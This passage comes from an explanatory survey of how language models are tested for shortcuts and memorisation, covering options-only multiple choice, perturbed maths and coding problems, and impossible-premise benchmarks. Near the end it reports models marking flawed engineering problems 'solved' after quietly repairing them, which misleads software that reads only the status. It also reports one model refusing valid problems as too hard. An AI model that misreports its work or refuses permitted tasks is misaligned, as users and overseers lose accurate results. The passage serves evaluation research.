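Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make them better at guessing from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. All 12 scored well above chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs, and it helped in at least 25 when the question was included.

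The models' written reasoning also gives some indication of how they chose. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 of these texts from ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on a superficial cue, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or guessed the missing question. When a model wrote down such a guess and answered correctly, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%.

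These percentages cover only the texts that guessed a question, so they do not show that 83% of all successes came from question inference. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, because a model that settles on a wrong option and writes a question to fit it will rarely arrive at the original question, which has a different answer. It is therefore unclear whether a model infers the question and then answers it, or chooses an answer and then thinks of a question for it. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning only as soft evidence of how a model reached its answer, although it passed three checks, including whether it mentioned cues they had planted in the options.

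### Does choices-only success invalidate a benchmark?

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that models' success without the question reveals a basic fault in multiple choice. Picking the correct option requires only telling it apart from the wrong ones, which can be much easier than producing an answer. To measure how much easier, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without the question and tested it on items it had not seen. It scored 83% on a revised TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag. Developers had revised both benchmarks partly because models could do well on the originals without the question.

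These scores are hard to compare because the number of options varies. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With *k* options, its accuracy is

$$a=s+\frac{1-s}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{a-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

| Benchmark | Model, seeing only the options | Options | Accuracy | Share *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | GPT-5, prompted | 4 | 55.7% | 41% |
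| MMLU | Qwen3-4B, trained | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, prompted | 10 | 23% | 14% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Qwen3-4B, trained | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | Qwen3-4B, trained | 4 | 93% | 91% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since a model may narrow down the options without knowing the answer. But it shows that the options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, reveal more about the answer than those in MMLU. Learning the patterns in MMLU-Pro raises the same small model from 14% to 34% on that benchmark. The trained classifier's result is evidence that the benchmark contains these patterns, but an ordinary model may not use them.

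By contrast, Balepur and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a model that works out the missing question and answers it has used the knowledge the test is meant to measure, and perhaps more. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* makes a similar argument about reading comprehension, where commercial models beat the majority-class rate on five benchmarks with both the passage and the question removed. Asking the models to eliminate options, or to imagine a passage that would justify one, gave about the same accuracy as the options alone. This is weak evidence that the models were already reasoning in these ways, since different methods can produce the same score.

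One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle.

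Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, try to separate correct answers that rely on a shortcut from those that rely on inferring the question. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if most of the models answer correctly and the guessed question does not match the original. Under this rule, the share of TruthfulQA items with a shortcut falls from 83% to 6%, but it is still 31% for HellaSwag. Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

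The 6% may be too low. If all the options are full sentences about the same topic, a model can guess the question even if it chose its answer by a superficial cue, and the rule would then clear the item. The unchanged ranking suggests that shortcuts do little harm to comparisons between models, but it does not show that the scores measure what they are supposed to.

### What success without the question leaves open

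A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it, as Chandak and colleagues concede. The scores often support this. If a model gets 90% with the question and 55% without it, its answer must have changed on at least 35% of the items, so the question must affect some of its answers. For the items it gets right both times, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the question affected the answer.

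When they answered without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well on SuperGPQA with the question removed as with the full prompt. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap for all three models, mostly by raising their scores on the full prompt.

Failure without the question is also inconclusive, because the model may use only a word or two of it, as input reduction showed. A partial-input test cannot detect this, but editing the question can.

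Removing the options while keeping the question shows how much the options contribute to accuracy. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed them from 2,576 medical questions, and the accuracy of 12 models fell by an average of 31.3 percentage points. Options also help in legitimate ways, by reminding the solver of a diagnosis or showing how specific an answer should be, so the drop is not a measure of shortcuts.

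### Measuring the shift in probability

Accuracy records only whether the chosen option is right. A finer comparison uses the probability that the same model gives each option with and without the question. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, define the *probability shift* of an option $x$, given a question $Q$ and a set of options $C$, as

$$\Delta P(x\mid C)=\log P(x\mid Q,C)-\log P(x\mid C).$$

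The second term is computed with an empty string in place of the question. A positive shift means the question made the option more likely. If the question has no effect, every shift is zero.

From this, Cho and colleagues construct a measure of *choice sensitivity*. They take the two options with the highest probability when the question is present, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and divide the gap between them into two parts:

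$$\Delta_{\text{choice}}=\log P(x_1\mid C)-\log P(x_2\mid C),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{question}}=\Delta P(x_1\mid C)-\Delta P(x_2\mid C).$$

The parts add up to the full gap. When $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is the larger part, Cho and colleagues count the selection as driven mainly by the options. They tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and found that 20–60% of selections met this condition. They conclude that these selections were independent of the question.

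That conclusion does not follow from the comparison. Here is an invented example with four options:

| Option | Probability without the question | Probability with the question | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.88 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.04 | −2.71 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

With the question, the top two options are A and B. Their $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is log(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, and their $\Delta_{\text{question}}$ is about 0.11, the difference between shifts of 0.98 and 0.88 before rounding. The measure therefore counts the choice of A as driven by the options. But without the question the model would have chosen C, and the question changed its answer by making C very unlikely. The measure does not reflect this because C is no longer in the top two.

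The opposite error is also possible. If the probabilities of A and B are 0.40 and 0.30 without the question, and 0.90 and 0.05 with it, then $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is 0.29 and $\Delta_{\text{question}}$ is 2.60. The selection counts as driven by the question, even though A would have been the answer without it.

The condition guarantees that the model already preferred $x_1$ to $x_2$ without the question, because the two parts have a positive sum and the larger one must therefore be positive. With only two options, the model would have given the same answer without the question. With four, it might have preferred a third option, so the 20–60% is not an estimate of how many answers were static. A simpler statistic would be the share of items on which the most probable option stays the same when the tester removes the question.

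Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the question mattered in many of the selections they attribute to the options. When Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions by letter, they attributed 23.6% of its selections to the options, and about 60% of those were correct. That is higher than the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored on MMLU after being trained to answer without the question. The two accuracies come from different models and cover different items, so the comparison is only suggestive.

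The upper end of the range comes mostly from the *cloze* format, in which the prompt does not list the options and the tester scores each one by its probability as a continuation of the question. This favors common or short phrases, whatever the question is. Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each HellaSwag item with "Hello, everyone." When scored by raw probability, Llama 3.1 8B selected it 93% of the time. Choice sensitivity was about 50–60% in this format, but 20–40% when the prompt listed the options, which is closer to how people use chat models.

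As a remedy, they propose ranking options by a normalised shift:

$$\mathrm{NPSQ}(Q,C,x)=\frac{\log P(x\mid Q,C)-\log P(x\mid C)}{-\log P(x\mid C)}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible shift for that option, so the maximum score is 1. The irrelevant greeting ranked first by this score in fewer than 0.2% of cases. NPSQ corrects for the appeal of an option's wording by changing how the tester picks an answer from the model's probabilities, but it does not make the model depend more on the question.

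### What to put in place of the question

Every such comparison depends on what the tester substitutes for the question. This can be an empty string or a *content-free input* such as "N/A", which fills the place of the question or text but carries no meaningful information. The model's probabilities for the answers then show which answer it favours without a question.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) uses content-free inputs such as "N/A" to correct a model's preference for particular labels in classification tasks. Suppose a model that labels reviews gives "N/A" a 70% probability of being positive and 30% of being negative. For a real review, it gives 60% positive and 40% negative. Dividing each probability by the one for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative, so the corrected label is negative. The review raised the probability of the negative label from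 30% to 40%, even though positive was still more likely before the correction.

The choice of content-free input affects the result. In sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 48.5% without correction, 64.5% with "N/A" and 57.3% with "abc". On film reviews, accuracy was higher with "abc" (77.5%) than with "N/A" (74.2%). Averaging over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string gave the best results on both tasks. A probability shift measured against a single replacement may therefore partly reflect the particular replacement chosen, so it is safer to try several.

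### How much usable information the question contains

Information theory has a counterpart to this shift. Shannon's mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, assuming unlimited computing power. An encrypted question therefore has as much Shannon information about its answer as the original, even though a model that cannot decrypt the question gets nothing from it. *V-information* counts only the information that a given family of models, $\mathcal V$, can use.

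Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend this measure to single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model, $g'$, to predict the answer from the input, and a second copy, $g$, to predict it from an empty input $\varnothing$. The second copy can learn only how common each answer is. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the *pointwise V-information* is

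$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 g'[x](y)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

If four answers are equally common and $g'$ gives the correct one a probability of 0.8, PVI is log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits. Averaging PVI over test examples estimates the V-information. When the input is unrelated to the answer, V-information is zero, so a constant answer cannot raise it on an unbalanced test the way it can raise accuracy. PVI is negative for a single example if the input makes the correct answer less likely than its overall frequency.

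To find what a question adds to its options, the empty input has to keep the options. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes *conditional V-information*, which holds part of the input fixed in this way. With questions $Q$, options $C$ and answers $Y$, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Q\to Y\mid C)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid C)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Q,C),$$

where each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the average of the negative log probability that the best model in the family gives to the correct answer. The first term comes from a model trained on the options alone and the second from a model trained on the full item.

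For one item, the PVI calculation looks like Cho and colleagues' probability shift for the correct option, but the probability shift compares one fixed model's outputs on two prompts, while PVI compares two models, each trained for its own kind of input. PVI therefore measures how much of the information in the input models of that type can learn to use, and a particular chatbot may use more or less. Training also takes a lot of compute for large models. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) avoids that by putting examples in the prompt, which brings the method closer to a probability shift.

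### Image questions without the image

Models that accept images can be tested in the same way, by removing the image and keeping the question. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models, including recent GPT and Gemini models, on 960 questions with and without the images. In the test without images, models that can work from text alone received just the question and options, and the others also received a plain grey image. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the images and from 49% to 60% without them. Most of the difference between the best and worst models therefore came from their use of the images, even though the text was enough to answer about half of the questions correctly.

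How much the image improves accuracy depends heavily on the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models on ten kinds of material, from chest X-rays to scene text. Including the image raised accuracy by 77.3 percentage points for one kind and by only 1.2 for another. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions for which text was almost no help, and the accuracy of six open models fell to between 1% and 9% without the image.

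Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training may do little to discourage a model from ignoring an image. Let $A$ be the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The lowest average loss a model can reach in training is the entropy $H(A\mid Q,V)$ if it uses the image and $H(A\mid Q)$ if it does not. The difference is the mutual information

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q).$$

If the question alone is nearly always enough to determine the answer, this difference is close to zero, and a model that ignores images does almost as well in training as one that uses them. The same algebra applies to multiple-choice questions if the question takes the place of the image and the options take the place of the question. It shows that training may not penalise a static answer, but it doesn't show that any particular model has learned to give one.

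When the image is missing, accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for testing GPT-5.1 without images. The first contained only the usual question, and the model often described an image that did not exist. The second also stated that there was no image and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks tested, so a test that uses only that prompt may underestimate how well a model can do without the image.

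Their main result also needs a correction for guessing. They report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when the images were missing. On a set of microscopy questions, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, which is 71% of its original score. But these questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and the model kept only 57% of its advantage over guessing.

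## Experiments that change the question so the answer should change

A *contrast pair* consists of two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as the car-wash and coffee-shop questions. A model that gives the same answer to both must get at least one wrong. Both prompts are complete, unlike those in a partial-input test, so the pair shows more directly whether the answer depends on the detail that differs.

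Gardner, Basmova and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They edited test items from ten datasets by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one item, the argument is that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to remove. This counts against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms, but supports the claim that schools should ban them. The best systems of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

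Gardner and colleagues also measured *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a system answers every item correctly. Suppose each question in a pair has two possible answers. A system that guesses at random and a system that never changes its answer both get 50% of the questions right, but the first is consistent on 25% of the pairs and the second on none.

A pair is valid only if the expected answer to the edited prompt is correct. Edits often fail this check, as about half of Welbl and colleagues' word swaps did. The edited prompt should also sound natural and be about as difficult as the original, or the model may get it wrong for reasons unrelated to the changed detail. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits without checking which ones cause errors, because selecting for errors would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. They also warn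 that contrast sets can only reveal failures, since a model that passes may still fail on a similar question outside the set.

A wrong answer to the altered prompt can have several causes, which call for different controls:

| Possible cause | Typical signs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites a memorised answer or method | The answer or method fits the original problem | Make the same kind of edit to unfamiliar problems |
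| The model reads the change but takes it for a mistake | The reasoning mentions the change and sets it aside | State that the wording is deliberate |
| The altered problem is harder | The errors vary, and few of them fit the original | Use equally hard problems that have no familiar original |

### Familiar mathematics problems

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each problem got two new versions, both with a new answer. One could be solved by the original method and the other could not. They tested 18 models, including these four:

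| Model | Original | New answer, same method | New answer, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The same-method version checks for memorised answers. A model that repeated the original answer would get this version wrong, but o1-mini did as well on it as on the original. The drop on the new-method version is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems more difficult.

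To separate the causes, the researchers looked at problems where a model failed the version that required a new method but had solved an easier version. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the new version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of the failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

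Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation of this kind, though these are rough estimates from a small sample. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem, so models more often reused the original problem's assumptions or method than its final answer.

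One small model shows much stronger signs of recitation. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the problems from MATH's public training set, but only 7.3% of their same-method versions. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. The edits were of the same kind in both sets, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop on the training problems.

New versions of known problems can reveal familiarity in the same way. *VeRA* (2026) compares 16 models' scores on known problems and newly generated versions of them. Average accuracy barely changed on one benchmark, but on problems from the AIME, a well-known American math competition, it fell in a way that indicated familiarity with the specific problems. In one example, a model still assumed that a grid was square when it no longer was.

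### Puzzles with an easier answer

Difficulty is a less likely explanation when the edit makes a problem easier. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most at primary-school level. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

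DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the original problems and 22.7% on the altered ones. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% and 29.9%. The average drop across all the models tested was 52 percentage points.

A model might reasonably treat "opposite directions" as a typo. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. On the altered problems, o1's score rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 22.7% to 26.3%. On average, the altered problems still scored 47 points below the originals without the instruction. Correcting supposed typos therefore explains part of o1's failures but probably few of DeepSeek-R1's, assuming both models took the instruction into account.

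The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by questioning the definition of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair.

The models may also have scored lower because they had no indication that the problems had been altered. Showing them five other altered problems with solutions raised the scores of nine leading models by an average of 10 points, but their scores remained far below those on the original problems.

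### Conditions that a model reads and then overrides

A model's written reasoning can help show whether it missed a condition or set it aside. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles. In one of the classic puzzles, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. A variation describes the pair as "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. One reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and solved the familiar puzzle. Another problem stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs, and a model dismissed that statement as a typo.

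Jang and colleagues used an automatic judge to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflected the stated conditions. They then calculated accuracy only for the attempts that passed this check:

$$\text{p-pass@1}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a_k=a_k^*]}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ passed the check and 0 otherwise, $\hat a_k$ is the model's answer and $a_k^*$ is the correct one. A low value means the model often answered incorrectly even though its reasoning reflected the conditions.

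When Qwen3-32B used extended reasoning on the puzzles, the share of its attempts that passed the check rose from 84.2% to 96.3%, but accuracy among those attempts fell from 74.3% to 38.3%. Missing the condition cannot explain this drop in accuracy. The check does not prove that the model understood the problem, though, because a model may restate a condition without working out what follows from it. Extended reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash (70.1% without it and 69.4% with it).

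Jang and colleagues also tried three prompts telling Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it should follow the instructions. On 34 altered AIME problems, its accuracy by the same measure rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, compared with 75% on the originals. Most of the gap remained, and some of what remained may be due to difficulty, because the altered problems require different solutions.

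Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures should not be applied to current models. The altered riddles and hidden-requirement questions described earlier show that the problem still existed in 2026, although the riddle experiment did not test extended reasoning.

### Medical questions without the correct option

An experiment can also keep the question and change the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that they started with 100 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA. A clinician who reviewed the altered questions confirmed that the new option was the only correct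 answer in 68 of them.

That review mattered because medical questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. Once the best option is removed, the second best may become a defensible answer. Without the review, the test could have penalised models for choosing it.

The six models were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting* reports that all were asked to reason step by step. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* lists the number of wrong answers as 6 of 68 for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Llama. These are probably drops in the number of correct answers, not total errors, because the largest drop in accuracy was 38%, which is 26 of 68.

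A net loss of six questions is weak evidence of an effect. If DeepSeek-R1 had got ten questions wrong only after the change and four wrong only before it, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.18.

The larger drops show that accuracy depended on having the familiar answer among the options, but not why. A model might have memorised the answer and picked the option that most resembled it. It might avoid "none" options because they are rarely correct in ordinary tests. Or the new task may be harder, since the model has to reject every remaining option instead of recognising a good one.

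Two further tests would help separate these explanations. Replacing a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers" would show whether the phrase itself causes errors, because the correct answer would still be available. Asking the question without options would show whether the model can produce the correct answer. If it can, but still chooses a wrong option when the correct one is missing, lack of medical knowledge is not the cause.

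The experiment also misses some kinds of memorisation. If the new option replaces the old correct one under the same letter, a model that has memorised that letter will still be marked correct. Reordering the options would prevent this.

### Coding tasks from one template

A template can produce many related questions that each need a different answer. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, wrote 60 templates for small programming tasks and filled each with 100 sets of values. In one template, the task is to write a Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two given positions. The positions change from question to question, so the same program cannot be correct for all of them.

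The questions within a template should be about equally hard, so if a model solves some and fails others, difficulty is a less likely explanation. Honarvar and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves to reduce the chance that models had memorised solutions. Two experienced programmers then solved one question from every template. This led to clearer wording in ten templates and corrections to ten sets of tests used for marking.

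Each of 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered every question five times at each of two temperature settings. Honarvar and colleagues calculated three scores for each template:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all attempts that are correct.
- *Correctness potential* is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in five attempts.
- *Consistent correctness* is the share of questions that it solves all five times.

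Correctness potential and consistent correctness help to separate the effect of the values from chance. Suppose one model always solves 80 of the 100 questions and never solves the other 20, so its success depends on the values. All three of its scores are 80%. A second model has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every question, whatever the values are. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its expected correctness potential is $1-0.2^5$, or more than 99.9%, and its expected consistent correctness is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

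The strongest models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the two Claude 3.5 models, had a median accuracy above 95% across the 60 templates, but each had unusually low accuracy on 9 to 14 of them. These scores show where a model fails but not whether it wrote a program for the wrong values. To find out, a tester could run each wrong program on the tests for the other questions from the same template.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made a similar comparison for test writing. They gave existing programs to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for tests that the programs would pass. They then made small changes to what the programs did and asked for new tests in a fresh session.

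One program counts the different strings in a list, and its altered version skips the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, although the altered program returns 9. Of the new tests, 23,977 failed on the altered programs. More than 99% of these passed on the original programs when they ran the part that had changed.

Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because random mistakes would rarely match the original so closely. But the models may not have memorised the programs either. They may have overlooked the edit, or inferred from the rest of the code what the program was supposed to do and treated the edit as a bug. The prompt's instruction to base the tests entirely on the supplied code makes the last explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Using unpublished programs would remove memorisation as an explanation.

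The average share of tests that passed fell from 100% to 66% after edits that changed what the programs did, but it also fell to 79% after edits that left their behaviour the same. Some of both drops may come from how Haroon and colleagues selected the programs. They kept only those for which all of a model's first tests had passed, and some tests would probably fail on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. Repeating the task on the unedited programs would provide the baseline needed to measure this effect.

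### Missing and nonsensical premises

Sometimes an edit leaves a question with no valid answer, and the model should say so. Yan and colleagues included 32 such text problems, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. None of the models got more than 15% of them right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 3.1%. Adding both the instruction to read literally and a worked example of an unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's only to 11.3%.

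Models have since improved on obvious nonsense. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench contains questions that use technical language but make no sense. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* quotes one about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases ("pyloric" refers to part of the stomach). According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, the second version has 100 questions and results for more than 80 models. Three automatic judges grade each reply as a clear objection, a partial objection or an acceptance of the nonsense.

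Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far better than all their competitors at objecting to nonsense prompts. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company had accepted the nonsense at least half the time. Claude models released late that year objected more than 70% of the time.

But the benchmark has no matching set of sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Its grades also depend partly on how a model responds, so a reply that points out the problem but then offers help may count as only a partial objection.

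Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* makes this second criticism, reporting that models' scores correlate at more than 0.95 with how often they agree with any of the top models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the top models object to nearly every question, agreeing with them is almost the same as scoring well. Comparing the grades with a separate judgement of whether each reply identified the nonsense would be better evidence.

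A model may be able to recognise a faulty question without objecting to it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a common failure when a prompt gives no hint that something may be wrong. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures the two steps separately. The detection rate is the share of faulty questions for which the model's reasoning mentions the problem. *Abstention at detection* is the share of those cases in which the model also declines to answer:

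$$\mathrm{A@D}=\frac{\text{questions where the model detects the problem and declines to answer}}{\text{questions where the model detects the problem}}$$

A low detection rate suggests that the model missed the fault, while a high detection rate with a low A@D means that it detected the fault and answered anyway.

Declining to answer is not always the most helpful response, and *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also gives credit for asking for the missing information or giving an answer that depends on a stated assumption. It includes 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, created by six kinds of edit. None of the models it lists did well on all six kinds.

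### Impossible problems and models of 2026

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version in which a changed value or assumption made the situation impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer and every impossibility. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

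The valid versions control for both difficulty and excessive refusal. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems but also 14 of the valid ones. Each time, its reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections were not evidence that it had found a flaw.

The best models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 flawed problems in the first round of tests. GPT-6 Astra also solved all 25 problems in a separate set of valid ones in each of three runs. On this test, these models no longer showed a gap between solving valid problems and rejecting impossible ones.

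Models that solved more of the valid problems did not always reject more of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 valid problems and rejected 7 of the 30 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Claude models' lead on nonsense questions therefore does not extend to every kind of faulty premise.

Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, although the model stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the reading, solved the corrected problem and reported the status as "solved".

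Eleven of the 12 replies repaired the problem in this way. An engineer reading the full reply would see the correction, but software reading only the status would miss it. Older or smaller models failed differently. In 14 of its 30 replies, Sonnet 5 did a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Abstention at detection (A@D) shows the difference between models more clearly. If every rejection by the three newer models was based on the flaw, they detected it in all 90 cases and rejected the problem in 78, an A@D of 87%. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8 detected the flaw in 15 of 30 cases and rejected the problem in 7 of those, an A@D of 47%. The assumption is reasonable because 275 of the 279 rejections by models other than GPT-OSS-120B named the flaw.

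Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models with two sets of status options. In the second set, "flawed" replaced "cannot solve", and the model had to name the type of defect and give a reason. The prompt still included no instruction to look for flaws.

| Model | Status options | Valid problems solved | Flawed problems rejected | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | "cannot solve" | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 12 |
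| Opus 5 | "flawed" | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | "cannot solve" | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | "flawed" | 19 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | "cannot solve" | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | "flawed" | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | "cannot solve" | 11 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | "flawed" | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 7 |

Many of the earlier failures therefore depended on how the model had to report its answer. The new options may also have prompted models to check for flaws, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned a flaw in most of its earlier failures. However, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems after the change.

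The results were also unstable. With the original options, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers varied that much. A single run can therefore be misleading, even for a recent model.

Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of simpler problems, which were standard and covered a single topic. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 23 of the 60 flawed versions (38%), compared with 13% on the harder set. Only 11 of those 23 replies stated the flaw. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the failures, since Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 solved all 52 of the valid problems in a separate set of the same kind, and Opus 5 solved at least 45.

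## Experiments that change only the wording or layout

A good model should give the same answer after a form change, such as rewording the question, reordering its options or changing its punctuation, whereas its answer should change between the two questions in a contrast pair.

### Making and checking the variants

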